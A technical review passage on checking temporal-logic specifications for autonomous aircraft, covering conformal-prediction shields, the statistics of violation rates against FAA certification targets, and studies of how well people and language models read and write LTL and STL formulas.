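Engineers have long monitored temporal-logic formulas during real flights. Doherty, Kvarnström and Heintz (2009), in *A temporal logic-based planning and execution monitoring framework for unmanned aircraft systems*, put a monitor on a modified Yamaha RMAX, a 3.6-metre unmanned helicopter, and tested it in real and simulated emergency missions, such as finding injured people and delivering supplies. The monitor used progression to update formulas as sensor data came in, and reported a violation as soon as one was certain. This is early enough for a mission planner to recover from a dropped crate, but too late to keep the aircraft out of a prohibited area, because the violation is certain only once the aircraft is inside.

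A predictive monitor evaluates the formula on a forecast instead. Conformal prediction is one way to measure the forecast's uncertainty. An engineer runs the predictor on recorded data that it was not fitted to and sorts the errors by size. If the 700th smallest of 1,000 airspeed errors is 2 feet per second, the true airspeed will be within 2 feet per second of a new prediction about 70 per cent of the time. This works for any predictor and any error distribution, as long as new data resemble the recorded data.

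Beirami and Islam (2026), in *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control*, used such intervals to filter a learned throttle controller for an F-16. They took the engine from AeroBench, a public F-16 simulation benchmark. Their version simulates only the airspeed and the engine's delayed response to the throttle, and holds everything else fixed in straight and level flight. The task was to keep a commanded airspeed, normally 500 feet per second. The formula required the airspeed to stay within a set percentage of the command during the last seconds of a 60-second run:

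G[T−W, T] ( |V − V_command| / V_command ≤ τ )

In the strictest case, the tolerance τ was 2 per cent and the window W was 5 seconds. The training reward did not include the formula.

Every tenth of a second, the shield predicts the airspeed for a range of throttle settings and calculates the lowest robustness within the interval around each prediction. At a tolerance of 2 per cent, the airspeed must stay between 490 and 510. A prediction of 507 with an interval of plus or minus 2 has a worst case of 509 and passes. A prediction of 509 has a worst case of 511, so the shield looks for another throttle setting. If none passes, it picks the one with the highest worst-case robustness, which may still be negative.

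Beirami and Islam compared this shield with the unfiltered policy and with what they call a "rule-based STL shield". That second shield only limits how fast the throttle can move and never evaluates the formula, so it appears in the table as a rate limiter. Each figure is the share of 20 runs that satisfied the formula.

| Conditions | Tolerance and window | No shield | Rate limiter | Conformal shield |
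|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5%, 10 s | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mild stress | 4%, 8 s | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Moderate stress | 3%, 6 s | 90% | 95% | 100% |
| Strong stress | 2%, 5 s | 60% | 75% | 95% |

The strong stress combined a different aerodynamic model, a cap on the throttle, sensor noise, delay and a sudden change in the commanded speed. Under it, 12, 15 and 19 out of 20 runs succeeded, which is a small sample for comparing controllers. The formula also became stricter as conditions worsened, so the table doesn't show how much of the decline came from the stricter formula and how much from the worse conditions.

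Throttle smoothing alone accounts for 15 of the 35 percentage points between no shield and the conformal shield, which also limits how fast the throttle can change. The other 20 points come from adding a predictor and choosing the throttle by its forecast, but the conformal interval may not have contributed. For a one-step forecast, a fixed-width interval lowers every throttle setting's margin by the same amount, so it doesn't change which setting has the largest margin. It affects only whether a setting passes. Testing the shield with the interval set to zero would show whether the interval helped.

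The 95 per cent figure is an observed rate, which the interval does not guarantee. Beirami and Islam set the interval at 70 per cent coverage for a single step, while the shield looks six steps ahead. If the errors were independent, all six would fall within their intervals only 12 per cent of the time (0.7⁶). Errors in successive steps are probably related, which would raise that figure. They also calibrated the interval under normal conditions, which the stress tests deliberately changed. They describe widening the interval as an option to allow for such changes.

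Filtering slowed the policy's response. When the commanded airspeed dropped from 500 to 450 feet per second under normal conditions, the unfiltered policy settled in 2.3 seconds, the rate-limited one in 4.7 and the one with the conformal shield in 6.3. Four extra seconds would rarely matter to an aircraft with 600 seconds to reach H. But the simulation doesn't include position or heading, so it cannot be used to test how such a shield would handle a keep-out area, where a late turn cannot be undone.

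## What a measured violation rate says about flight

The table lists results from earlier sections, with what counted as a failure in each test and how many runs produced the rate.

| Study | What counted as a failure | Runs | Conditions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, GenZ-LTL | robot broke the formula for good | 2,000 | simulated, normal | 1% |
| Meng and colleagues, TGPO on a quadrotor | formula not satisfied, for any reason | 35,840 | simulated, no wind | 13.5% |
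| Aloor and colleagues, airport circuit | aircraft did not reach its destination | 100 | simulated, no wind | 30% |
| Beirami and Islam, F-16 throttle with conformal shield | airspeed left its band near the end of the run | 20 per condition | simulated, normal and strong stress | 0% and 5% |
| Aksaray and colleagues, parcel drone | delivery late or incomplete | 400,000 | simulated, during training | 14.7% |
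| Sakano and colleagues, ROVER | kart exceeded 90 km/h | 100 | video game, after retraining | 17% |
| Singletary and colleagues, F-16 filter | aircraft crossed the boundary or left its altitude band | 14 | real flight, pilot trying to break the limits | 0% |

These rates can't be ranked because they measure different things. The quadrotor's 13.5 per cent includes late arrivals, while GenZ-LTL's 1 per cent excludes them. Aloor and colleagues would count a flight as a success if the aircraft cut across the airport circuit but still reached the runway. The runs also differ in length. A quadrotor run lasts 10 seconds and an F-16 run lasts 60, but the formula covers only the last 5 to 10 seconds of the F-16 run.

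Each rate is also an average over a particular mix of tasks. Aloor and colleagues drew starts and destinations uniformly, but real traffic is not uniform. Their method did worst on landings from the east, with a success rate of 30 per cent. With equal traffic from each side, about 43 per cent of landings fail. If seven arrivals in ten came from the east and one from each of the other three sides, 59 per cent would fail with the same policy.

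A large number of runs may come from only a few trained networks. Guo and colleagues, for example, tested five trained networks per method. On one formula, LTL2Action had an average violation rate of 49 per cent, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points across its five networks. With 100 runs per network, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of only about 5 points, so most of the spread came from differences between the networks. An aircraft carries one network, so its operator needs the violation rate for that network rather than the average.

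### How much a small test can show

If the true violation rate is p, the chance of seeing no violations in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives a 95 per cent upper bound on the rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n, this is close to 3/n.

| Runs without a violation | Highest rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 14 | 19% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

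The throttle controller's clean record under normal conditions is compatible with a violation rate of one in seven runs. The real F-16's 14 clean test points are compatible with an even higher rate, although this calculation uses the count alone and ignores what engineers know about the aircraft's physics. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean runs, or about 4,700 runs in total if one of them has a violation.

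The F-16 study had too few runs to compare two controllers. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one if both controllers were equally good. The table shows this probability for the runs under strong stress.

| Comparison | Violations in 20 runs each | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal shield and no shield | 1 and 8 | 0.02 |
| Conformal shield and rate limiter | 1 and 5 | 0.18 |
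| Rate limiter and no shield | 5 and 8 | 0.50 |

At the usual threshold of 0.05, the conformal shield did significantly better than no shield, but not significantly better than limiting how fast the throttle moves. The first result is borderline, because a standard correction for three comparisons raises its p-value to 0.06. If the true violation rates were 5 and 25 per cent, about 60 runs per controller would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Those runs should take little computing time in a simulation that tracks only airspeed and engine power.

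Average robustness is not enough to compare the methods either. Beirami and Islam report the same average, 0.017, for the rate limiter and the conformal shield under strong stress, although one violated the formula five times as often as the other.

### From one leg to a hundred

Even a low violation rate per leg can make a violation likely over many legs. If each leg has an independent 1 per cent chance of a violation, the chance of at least one in 100 legs is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. At 5 per cent per leg, the chance passes 63 per cent after 20 legs. To keep the chance over 100 legs at 1 per cent, the rate per leg must be about 1 in 10,000, which would take about 30,000 runs without a violation to show.

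But the legs may not be independent. Suppose the policy always fails on 1 per cent of routes, perhaps those with a narrow gap beside R, and never fails on the rest. An aircraft that flies a new random route each time has a 63 per cent chance of at least one violation in 100 legs, but one that repeats the same route has either no violations or 100. If every test run uses a new random route, the test rate is 1 per cent whether failures are independent or confined to certain routes, so a tester should also repeat individual routes.

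### Certification targets

Aviation regulators set acceptable probabilities per flight hour, based on the severity of the consequences. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives guidance on assessing the systems of large transport airplanes. It supports *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the agency's rule that standardised the criteria for those assessments. The last column of the table applies the 3/n rule to flight hours.

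| Severity | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour | Clean hours needed to show it by testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | slightly more work for the crew | about 10⁻³ | 3,000 |
| Major | significantly smaller safety margins | about 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 |
| Hazardous | much smaller margins, or serious injury to a few people | about 10⁻⁷ | 30 million |
| Catastrophic | several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | about 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion |

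Older European guidance, *AMJ25.1309 Change15*, explains the strictest figure. It starts from a total allowable risk of 10⁻⁷ per hour. The regulators "arbitrarily" assumed that an aeroplane has about 100 failure conditions that could prevent a safe flight and landing, and gave each an equal share of that risk.

Entering area R without clearance could belong in almost any row, because it may have little effect if the area is empty but could be catastrophic if another aircraft is crossing. The formula is the same in both cases, so someone has to assess the consequences separately.

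Converting a violation rate per run into a rate per hour requires knowing how often the tested situation arises in flight. The FAA defines the average probability per flight hour as the number of occurrences expected over the life of all aircraft of a type, divided by their total flight hours. In practice, engineers usually take the probability for a flight of average length and divide it by that length. Suppose a policy violates 1 per cent of keep-out instructions and receives one on each two-hour flight. Its violation rate is 0.005 per hour, which is five times the limit for a minor failure and 500 times the limit for a major one. With four instructions per flight, the rate is about 0.02 per hour.

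Converting violations per run to violations per flight hour depends on how often the simulated stresses occur in flight, not just on the length of the simulation. One violation in 20 one-minute throttle runs would mean three per hour only if the aircraft met the full set of stresses, including a sudden change in commanded speed, every minute. If it met them once in a two-hour flight, the rate would be 0.025 per hour.

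Nobody can fly three billion test hours, which is about 340,000 years. Ten thousand computers, each simulating flight at a thousand times real speed, could simulate that many hours in under two weeks, but the measured violation rate would apply only to the simulator. A real hazard that the simulator leaves out could easily occur more than once in a billion hours.

The FAA accepts development assurance alongside testing as a way to find design errors in complex systems. Development assurance is a planned process for finding and correcting errors in requirements, design and implementation, and it must be more rigorous where the consequences of an error are worse. When a learned policy flies into R while all its hardware works, the fault is closer to a design error than a component failure. The policy's measured violation rate would therefore be only part of the evidence, and the FAA warns that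 meeting the numerical targets may not be enough.

The FAA also requires that no single failure be catastrophic, and it treats failures as single unless the applicant can show that they are independent. If a policy breaks the formula in 1 run out of 100 and an independent shield misses 1 violation in 100, the combined violation rate is 1 in 10,000. But if both use the same labelling function, one false report of clearance makes both fail, and multiplying the two rates gives a figure that is far too low.

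### Estimating rare violations

Ordinary simulation becomes expensive when violations are rare. To estimate a rate of one in a million to within about 10 per cent, a tester needs to see about 100 violations, which takes 100 million runs. Scher and colleagues use robustness to reach the rare cases in stages:

1. Simulate runs with random noise, such as gusts or sensor errors, and find a robustness threshold that about half of them fall below.
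2. Generate new noise that keeps the runs below that threshold.
3. Find a lower threshold that about half of the new runs fall below, and repeat until the threshold reaches zero, where the formula fails.
4. Multiply the fractions from all the stages.

In the running example, the first stage might keep flights that clear R by less than 300 metres, and the second might keep those that clear it by less than 220 metres. If each stage halves the probability, twenty stages reach about one in a million. With 250 samples per stage, that is 5,000 samples, although finding each one can take several simulations.

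Scher and colleagues checked the method on cases where violations were common enough to count directly. One was a car controller trained by reinforcement learning, with noise on its laser distance sensor. In the others, a conventional controller flew a small fixed-wing plane that had to reach a wire and perch on it within 0.66 seconds.

| Case | Staged estimate of violation probability | Direct count |
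|---|---|---|
| Learned car controller, sensor noise | 0.5% | 0.4 ± 0.05% |
| Plane, uncertain starting position | 0.85% | 0.60 ± 0.08% |
| Plane, noisy control surface | 0.026% | 0.13 ± 0.02% |

The last estimate is too low by a factor of five. It used 18,189 simulations, compared with 50,000 for the direct count. But direct counting with 18,189 runs would have found about 24 violations, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20 per cent. The staged method should have an advantage over direct counting at much lower probabilities, but nobody can check its estimates there by counting.

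Scher and colleagues also derive an error bound for linear systems. If K stages have N samples each and every stage keeps at least a fraction δ of its runs, the chance that the estimate is at least λ times the true probability is at most

e^(−2δ²(ln λ)²N/K)

With δ = 0.5, ten stages and 250 samples per stage, the chance of overestimating by a factor of two or more is at most 0.25 per cent. The inequality does not cover underestimates, as with the plane's control surface, which are the dangerous errors for safety. Scher and colleagues leave bounds for nonlinear systems to future work.

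The staged search still helps engineers find the cause of violations. The plane's failing runs commonly included a negative disturbance to the control surface at 0.21 seconds. A designer can work on that without trusting the exact probability.

The search also relies on robustness changing gradually with the noise. Robustness based on distances does this, but the robustness of the clearance proposition jumps between minus and plus infinity. If a radio error can change the time at which clearance registers, the tester should estimate that risk separately.

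### When conditions change

All these calculations assume that the test conditions match those in flight. Scher and colleagues require the noise distribution to be known and note that obtaining it is a research topic of its own. An error in that distribution matters more the rarer the violation is. For example, if a flight violates the formula whenever a normally distributed gust exceeds some limit, and real gusts vary 20 per cent more than the model assumes, the model underestimates the violation rate by a larger factor when violations are rarer.

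| Violation probability in the model | Violation probability in flight | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 200 | 5 times |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 27,000 | 37 times |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 3.4 million | 290 times |

More simulations with the wrong gusts would only give a more precise wrong answer.

Conformal prediction also depends on new runs resembling the recorded ones. Suppose 999 test flights all have a robustness of at least 40 metres. If the next flight takes place under the same conditions, each of the 1,000 flights is equally likely to be the worst, so the next one has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of falling below 40 metres. The argument fails if only the next flight takes place in a storm. The 1 in 1,000 figure is an average over possible sets of test flights, which is why it takes fewer runs than the 95 per cent bound above.

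Beirami and Islam suggest widening the prediction interval, but the engineer must first choose how large a change in conditions to allow for. One simple measure is ε, the largest difference in any event's probability between the old and new conditions. The violation probability can then rise by at most ε. To keep a limit of 1 in 1,000, ε has to be smaller than 1 in 1,000, and checking that would take thousands of flights in the new conditions. With an ε of 10 per cent, one flight in ten could still violate the formula even if a test found no violations.

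Good performance under stress is some evidence that a policy can handle changes like those in the test, but not other kinds of change. Beirami and Islam call their stress results a strong probabilistic guarantee, but they did not bound the difference between the calibration runs and the stressed ones, so the results show only how the shield performed under four chosen sets of conditions. Guo and colleagues found that every method they tested did worse when they enlarged the coloured zones or added more. Those changes are much milder than many that an aircraft could meet.

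### Four failures behind one rate

Suppose an operator tests the running example on 1,000 flights, and the software reports that 950 satisfied the formula. In this invented case, a full investigation finds the following:

| What happened | Flights | Software's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft entered R without clearance | 10 | violated |
| Aircraft reached H late or not at all | 40 | violated |
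| Aircraft entered R after the software took another flight's clearance for its own | 8 | satisfied |
| Aircraft reached H on time but flew on instead of holding there | 12 | satisfied |
| Aircraft did what the pilot wanted | 930 | satisfied |

The reported failure rate is 5 per cent, but 7 per cent of flights did not do what the pilot wanted. Eighteen flights entered closed airspace, although the software recorded only ten of these violations.

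The deadline is part of the formula, so arriving late violates it just as entering a prohibited area does. A useful test report therefore counts violations of each clause separately. In tests by Guo and colleagues, LTL2Action satisfied one formula in 17 per cent of runs and violated it in 1 per cent, so most runs ran out of time. On the formula with the 49 per cent violation rate, it succeeded in 8 per cent. The second result would be much more alarming in an aircraft, even though the success rates are similar.

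Simulated tests ustake the propositions' truth values straight from the simulator, so their violation rates include no labelling errors. In flight, labelling errors can hide real violations or create false ones. Suppose 1 per cent of flights violate the formula, and the software misses 15 per cent of those and wrongly reports a violation on 2 per cent of the other flights. The measured rate is then 0.01 × 0.85 + 0.99 × 0.02, or 2.8 per cent, and seven out of ten reported violations are false. As a policy improves, labelling errors account for a larger share of the measured rate. An operator can detect these errors only by checking a sample of flights, including some that the software passed, against an independent record such as the controller's own log.

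F h is true as soon as the aircraft reaches H, even if it leaves a second later. A pilot who names a holding point probably wants the aircraft to stay there, which needs a different formula. More test flights would not reveal this mistake, because the software checks every flight against the same formula. Under FAA guidance on development assurance, applicants should verify that the design meets its requirements and also validate that the requirements are complete and correct. A violation rate helps only with verification. An operator could not easily add a probability for badly written formulas either, since the FAA does not currently consider it feasible to quantify crew errors.

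## Whether people can read and write the formulas

Test flights cannot reveal a badly written formula, so someone who knows what the pilot wanted has to find the mistake by reading the formula. Turning an instruction into a formula is a separate skill from working out whether a finished formula allows only flights that the pilot would accept. If software writes the formulas, pilots may never need to learn to write them, but somebody still needs to be able to check them.

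Researchers often recommend temporal logic on the grounds that people can read it. This is plausible, since G (r → c) is short and each letter stands for something a pilot understands, whereas the weights of a neural network mean nothing to a reader. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) searched for papers on temporal logic from 2012 to 2022 and found 25 that claimed people could interpret formal specifications. Three cited social-science research in support, but none reported an experiment in which anyone other than the authors tried to interpret the formulas.

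### Checking a formula

Siu and colleagues ran such an experiment with 62 adults. They recruited volunteers from the general public and from research groups in formal methods, the branch of computer science that uses logic to specify and verify systems. Participants judged formulas for a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding red players, who never moved. Each question showed a starting position and an STL formula that limited where blue could go and when. There were three possible answers:

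- valid: every plan that satisfies the formula wins the game
- invalid: no plan can satisfy the formula
- invalid: some plan satisfies the formula but loses the game

Participants first learned the rules and notation and answered practice questions with feedback. Each then judged 30 formulas and earned extra money for correct answers.

A pilot checking a formula faces much the same question. Take this attempt at the running example:

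F≤600 (h ∧ (¬r W c))

The formula contains the right parts, but the keep-out rule is inside the "eventually", so it applies only from when the aircraft reaches H. An aircraft that flies round R and reaches H at 500 seconds satisfies the formula, but so does one that flies straight through R without clearance, reaches H at 400 seconds and then stays out of R. A checker who pictures only the first flight will approve the formula.

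On average, participants judged 45 per cent of the formulas correctly, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among the three answers would give about 33 per cent. Half of the formulas were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50 per cent.

Participants leaned towards that strategy. More than half of their answers were right for valid formulas, but less than half were right for formulas that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may stop looking once they have found one winning plan. This approval bias is dangerous in a safety check because approving a bad formula could send an aircraft through closed airspace, whereas rejecting a good one only wastes time.

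A supervisor also could not have found the doubtful answers by asking participants how sure they were. Participants were only about a tenth of a standard deviation more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. The 13 familiar with formal methods were very confident, and their confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. Familiarity correlated only weakly with higher scores (0.28).

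Siu and colleagues presented the formulas as raw STL, as English with the nested parts indented, and as a decision tree. People tended to prefer the English, but the format did not significantly affect their accuracy. Unfamiliar symbols were therefore probably not the main difficulty. Working out everything a rule permits can be just as hard in English.

*STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) reports a follow-up experiment designed to make people explore what a formula allows. The blue player had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one square of a red player. One group only judged each formula valid or invalid. Two other groups first had to draw paths that satisfied the formula, either three winning paths to answer "valid" or one losing path to answer "invalid". For one of these two groups, software rejected any path that broke the formula.

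| | 2023 experiment | 2024 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 62 | 55 |
| Formulas per person | 30 | 10 |
| Symbols per formula | 17 to 49 | 43 to 97 |
| Possible answers | 3 | 2 |
| Score from random guessing | 33% | 50% |
| Average score | 45% | 65% |

Much of the rise from 45 to 65 per cent comes from the second experiment having two possible answers instead of three. If people either knew the answer or guessed at random, they knew it about 18 per cent of the time in the first experiment and 30 per cent in the second. The games and formulas also differed, so even this smaller gap doesn't show that people had become better at checking.

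Drawing paths roughly doubled the time people spent but made no significant difference to their scores. The average score was 62 per cent without drawing, 66 per cent with drawing and 67 per cent with drawing and feedback. Each group had fewer than 20 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

The approval bias did not clearly recur, since accuracy did not depend significantly on whether the formula was valid. But the drawings show how examples can mislead. When a formula was invalid, people who answered incorrectly were more likely to have drawn paths that satisfied it. They had found winning paths that the formula permitted but missed that it also permitted a losing one.

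One participant took a more promising approach and imagined a robot that was trying to get caught. A checker could likewise imagine a pilot determined to cross R without clearance and ask whether the formula above forbids it, which would expose the mistake.

### Writing a formula

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, studied how people write LTL as well as how they read it. The project began after two of them attended a talk in which a roboticist introduced LTL with a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. They then ran four rounds of questions over two years:

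1. In 2020, 90 students on an applied-logic course wrote questions for each other and answered them. The wrong answers supplied a first list of possible misconceptions.
2. In 2021, 57 students on the same course answered 19 questions about a panel of coloured lights.
3. Later that year, 29 researchers who already knew some LTL answered nine questions each. Most of them worked in formal methods.
4. In 2022, 11 students answered 19 questions about a toy locomotive and explained their reasoning aloud.

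The table shows how often people made mistakes in the last three rounds. The bottom row includes only mistakes that Greenman and colleagues matched to a misconception, so the full error rates may be higher.

| Task | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a formula for an English sentence | 47% | 28% | 47% |
| Explain a formula in English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| Decide whether one trace satisfies a formula | 12% | 3% | 14% |

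Every group made about twice as many mistakes when writing formulas as when explaining them. Part of the gap may be an artefact, because an English explanation can hide a misunderstanding. "Red is on until Green is on" is an acceptable translation of Red U Green whatever the reader thinks "until" means. But writing is also harder in itself, because a formula has to include everything that English leaves for the listener to fill in. The most common mistake in every round was leaving out an "always".

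That mistake can disable a keep-out rule completely. Suppose clearances can lapse, and an author wants to write "the aircraft is never in R without a clearance in force". The correct formula is G (r → c), but the author writes r → c, which applies only to the first moment of the flight. An aircraft that takes off outside R satisfies this formula no matter how often it later enters R without a clearance.

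Another mistake concerns "eventually", and even experts made it. Suppose the pilot says, "Reach H, and from then on stay out of R." A natural attempt is

F (h ∧ G ¬r)

F accepts any arrival at H, though the author is probably thinking of the first. An aircraft that reaches H at 200 seconds, crosses R at 300, returns to H at 500 and then stays out of R satisfies the formula. The formula for the first arrival is ¬h U (h ∧ G ¬r). Four researchers made this kind of mistake when asked to write a formula for a light that is on in exactly one state. Greenman and colleagues found the same assumption in a published robotics paper and suggest adding an operator that means "the first time".

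Participants had the most trouble reading "until". About half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 read strong until as weak until, forgetting that the second condition must eventually come true. A reader who does this would think ¬r U c correctly translates "stay out of R until cleared" and would miss the mistake described at the start.

Others thought that the first condition must stop being true when the second begins. This confusion is understandable because the English word "until" only sometimes implies such a change. In Prasad, Greenman and colleagues' slides *Eventually, Understanding* (2026), "The robot won't leave the dock until its battery is full" doesn't oblige the robot to leave once it has charged, but "The robot's motor is always on until it reaches the destination" suggests that the motor then stops. Similarly, the flight instruction "stay out of R until cleared" doesn't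 oblige the aircraft to enter R afterwards, but "hold at H until cleared" usually means that it should leave once cleared.

These questions were short and abstract, and the students all took the same course with the same instructor. A later study, *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, covered students on two other courses, one at a British university, as well as specialists at a research symposium. Writing formulas was again the hardest task, and the specialists also made mistakes.

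That study included formulas for traces that end, as every flight recording does, and participants made mistakes specific to these formulas. Suppose an operator requires that after every visit to H, the aircraft must visit H again. On an endless trace, this describes a patrol. On a recording that ends, no visit follows the last one, so every flight that reaches H violates the rule. Several participants missed this kind of consequence and thought that a long enough trace would satisfy the formula.

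*A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes a free online course companion based on the list of misconceptions. It asks multiple-choice questions in which each wrong answer reflects a known misconception. If a learner keeps choosing formulas that lack an "always", the tutor explains that point and sets more questions about it.

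By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 questions and got 23 per cent wrong. The most common misconception, which accounted for 29 per cent of the wrong answers, was assuming an "always" that the formula did not contain. The error rate is lower than for students writing formulas from scratch, but these users chose answers from a list, which is easier. They answered only about nine questions each on average, so the figures are weak evidence of what prolonged practice could achieve.

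### Would pilots do better?

None of the studies described here reports results for pilots, air traffic controllers or drone operators, so any claim about whether pilots can check these formulas extrapolates from results for other groups.

A grid game differs from a cockpit, and Siu and colleagues decline to apply their percentages directly to people who operate real robots. The game was easier in some ways, because the opponents stood still, there was no wind, and everyone knew exactly what counted as winning. But the participants had no experience of the game to draw on, whereas a pilot might notice at once that a formula gives R no ceiling.

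Experience can also mislead readers. Siu and colleagues cite experiments by Vinter and others with computer scientists trained in Z, a formal language for describing software. When a formula referred to things in the real world, they tended to rely on everyday reasoning instead of the logic. A pilot who sees c defined as "cleared into R" may assume that the permission ends if the controller withdraws it, but under ¬r W c, the first clearance lifts the restriction permanently.

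Participants in both checking experiments also had little practice, which pilots could get through training. Vinter's results suggest that the training would have to be long, because years of experience best predicted correct interpretation, while short courses helped people read the notation but not interpret it correctly. Greenman's results also suggest this, since the researchers made fewer mistakes than the students but still got more than a quarter of their formulas wrong. In the 2024 checking experiment, familiarity with formal methods made no significant difference.

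Pilots train intensively on procedures, but mostly on following them and noticing departures from them, which is closer to judging one trace than to judging a formula. Someone checking a formula has to find a flight that obeys every rule and still goes wrong, which is more like an auditor's work. Siu and colleagues suggest borrowing from the training of auditors and quality inspectors, and Hurley and colleagues propose testing lawyers, compliance officers and forensic accountants. In aviation, the people who design procedures or investigate accidents may be better suited to checking formulas than line pilots.

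Software could instead ask people to judge single flights. In Greenman's study, even students rarely made mistakes when judging a single trace. Siu and colleagues reanalysed those answers and found higher accuracy than in their own experiment, although people still had more trouble recognising traces that violated the formula than those that satisfied it. The comparison is imperfect because Greenman's participants had studied LTL and chose between two answers instead of three.

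Prasad and colleagues use this approach in a tool called PICK, which looks for a trace that satisfies one candidate formula but violates another. A person says whether the trace is acceptable, and the tool discards the formulas that classify it differently. In the running example, it could distinguish ¬r U c from ¬r W c by describing a flight that never received clearance, stayed out of R and reached H on time. A pilot who accepts that flight rules out the strong until, ¬r U c, without seeing either formula.

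The study's participants knew essentially no LTL. They needed a median of 13 classifications for nine candidate formulas, 10 for seven and eight for three. That is manageable before departure but too slow for an instruction that arrives in flight. The method also relies on the right formula being among the candidates. If the pilot's answers eliminate all of them, the tool reports a problem, but a wrong candidate that matches every answer can survive.

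The choice of flights also matters. Hurley and colleagues suggest showing people flights that only just satisfy a formula, which software can find by looking for low robustness. This would help with a badly chosen threshold, because the pilot would see an aircraft passing close to the edge of R. It might not expose the misplaced keep-out rule in F≤600 (h ∧ (¬r W c)), because a flight can cross the middle of R on its way to H and still satisfy that formula by a wide margin.

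An experiment with pilots could settle much of this. Researchers would give the pilots realistic instructions paired with formulas, some deliberately wrong, and ask one group to judge the formulas and another to judge sample flights. The researchers should report missed mistakes and false alarms separately, because an average score can hide a bias toward approval.

### When software writes the first draft

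*Do AI assistants help students write formal specifications?* (Capozucca, Yampolskyi and colleagues, 2025) tested how using ChatGPT affects the specifications students write. The students used the B-method, which describes software by its possible states, the operations that change them and the properties that must always hold. The B-method is not a temporal logic, but it also requires an author to turn plain English into exact statements. Six students took part in 2023 and ten in 2024. Each wrote one specification alone and later wrote another of similar difficulty with ChatGPT.

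| Year | Average correctness alone | Average correctness with ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 78% | 60% |
| 2024 | 73% | 71% |

Students who said they had relied little on ChatGPT produced better specifications. Stronger students may have needed it less, so this doesn't show that relying on it did harm. The study also had no control group that wrote the second specification alone, so part of the decline could come from the exercise itself. The students who did well found ChatGPT more useful for identifying which operations to specify than for writing the specifications.

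The models available to those students are now well out of date. In *Feedback Makes Perfect* (Ye and Yin, 2026), the strongest language models translated about 89 per cent of English requirements into correct STL at the first attempt. The researchers in Greenman's study did less well in LTL, although the questions were different. With help this accurate, people mainly have to check the formulas.

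Suppose the software drafts 100 formulas and 89 are right. A person who correctly judges 65 per cent of both right and wrong formulas would approve about 58 of the right ones and four of the wrong ones. The share of wrong formulas would fall from 11 per cent before the check to about 6 per cent among those approved. But the checker would also reject 31 right formulas, so about four out of five rejections would be mistaken. A checker with the approval bias found in the 2023 experiment would probably reject fewer right formulas, but could approve more than half of the wrong ones.

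Ye and Yin hide the formula from the user and translate it back into English. In one example, a user asks for a blind to stay closed for the next five minutes. The software writes a formula with "eventually" instead of "always", and restates it as "the blind is closed at some point within the next 300 seconds". The user sees the mistake and corrects it in ordinary words.

A difference in tasks may explain why this seems to conflict with the finding that English text did not improve accuracy. Siu's participants had to work out every consequence of a rule for a game, while Ye and Yin's users only had to compare a sentence with what they had meant. The comparison is easier if the restatement spells out the consequences. For example, "The aircraft stays out of R until it is cleared, and the flight fails if clearance never comes" describes a strong until, but without the last clause it could describe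 either a strong or a weak one. A diagram might also help, and *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) discusses a tool that draws formulas as timelines.

Ye and Yin tested the method with real users on 40 requirements, using seven language models of very different ability. Users accepted a formula in 202 of the 280 sessions, or 72 per cent. With the four strongest models, they accepted between 92.5 and 100 per cent, usually after at most one or two corrections. These rates don't show how many of the accepted formulas were correct. In a separate audit, experts confirmed 629 of 634 accepted formulas, but an automated judge had accepted those, not users. To measure how well people catch mistakes this way, an experimenter would have to show them restatements of wrong formulas and count how many they accept.

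## Tools that write the formula for the pilot

Even trained people often write temporal-logic formulas incorrectly, so several tools write the formula from something a pilot can supply more easily.

| Route | What the pilot supplies | What the software produces | How an error can come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template | a choice of template and entries for its blanks | the template's formula with the blanks filled in | the pilot rereads the sentence, or a program finds a requirement that no aircraft could guarantee |
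| Translation | an ordinary sentence | a formula from a language model | repeated translations disagree, or the planned path looks wrong |
| Judgements | verdicts on example flights | a formula that fits the verdicts | the formula contains an odd clause or misjudges a new flight |

### Filling in a template

Many instructions have one of a few common forms. Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett collected such forms in 1999 as specification patterns, which are formulas with blanks for the propositions. Menghi and colleagues later derived 22 patterns for robots. Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, draw on both collections for a short library. These are some of its patterns, with the flight propositions filled in:

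| Pattern | Formula | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Visit | F h | Reach H |
| Avoid | G ¬r | Keep out of R |
| Patrol | G F a | Keep returning to A |
| Reach and stay | F G h | Go to H and hold there |
| Avoid until | ¬r U c | Stay out of R until cleared |

The last row is the mistranslation described at the start. It is wrong because strong until requires the clearance to come eventually. Dwyer's version of the pattern uses weak until, while the robot version uses strong until. The strong form is right when the robot itself brings about the second condition, for example by reaching a certain house. A pilot who picked "avoid until" from a menu would not know which of the two formulas it stood for.

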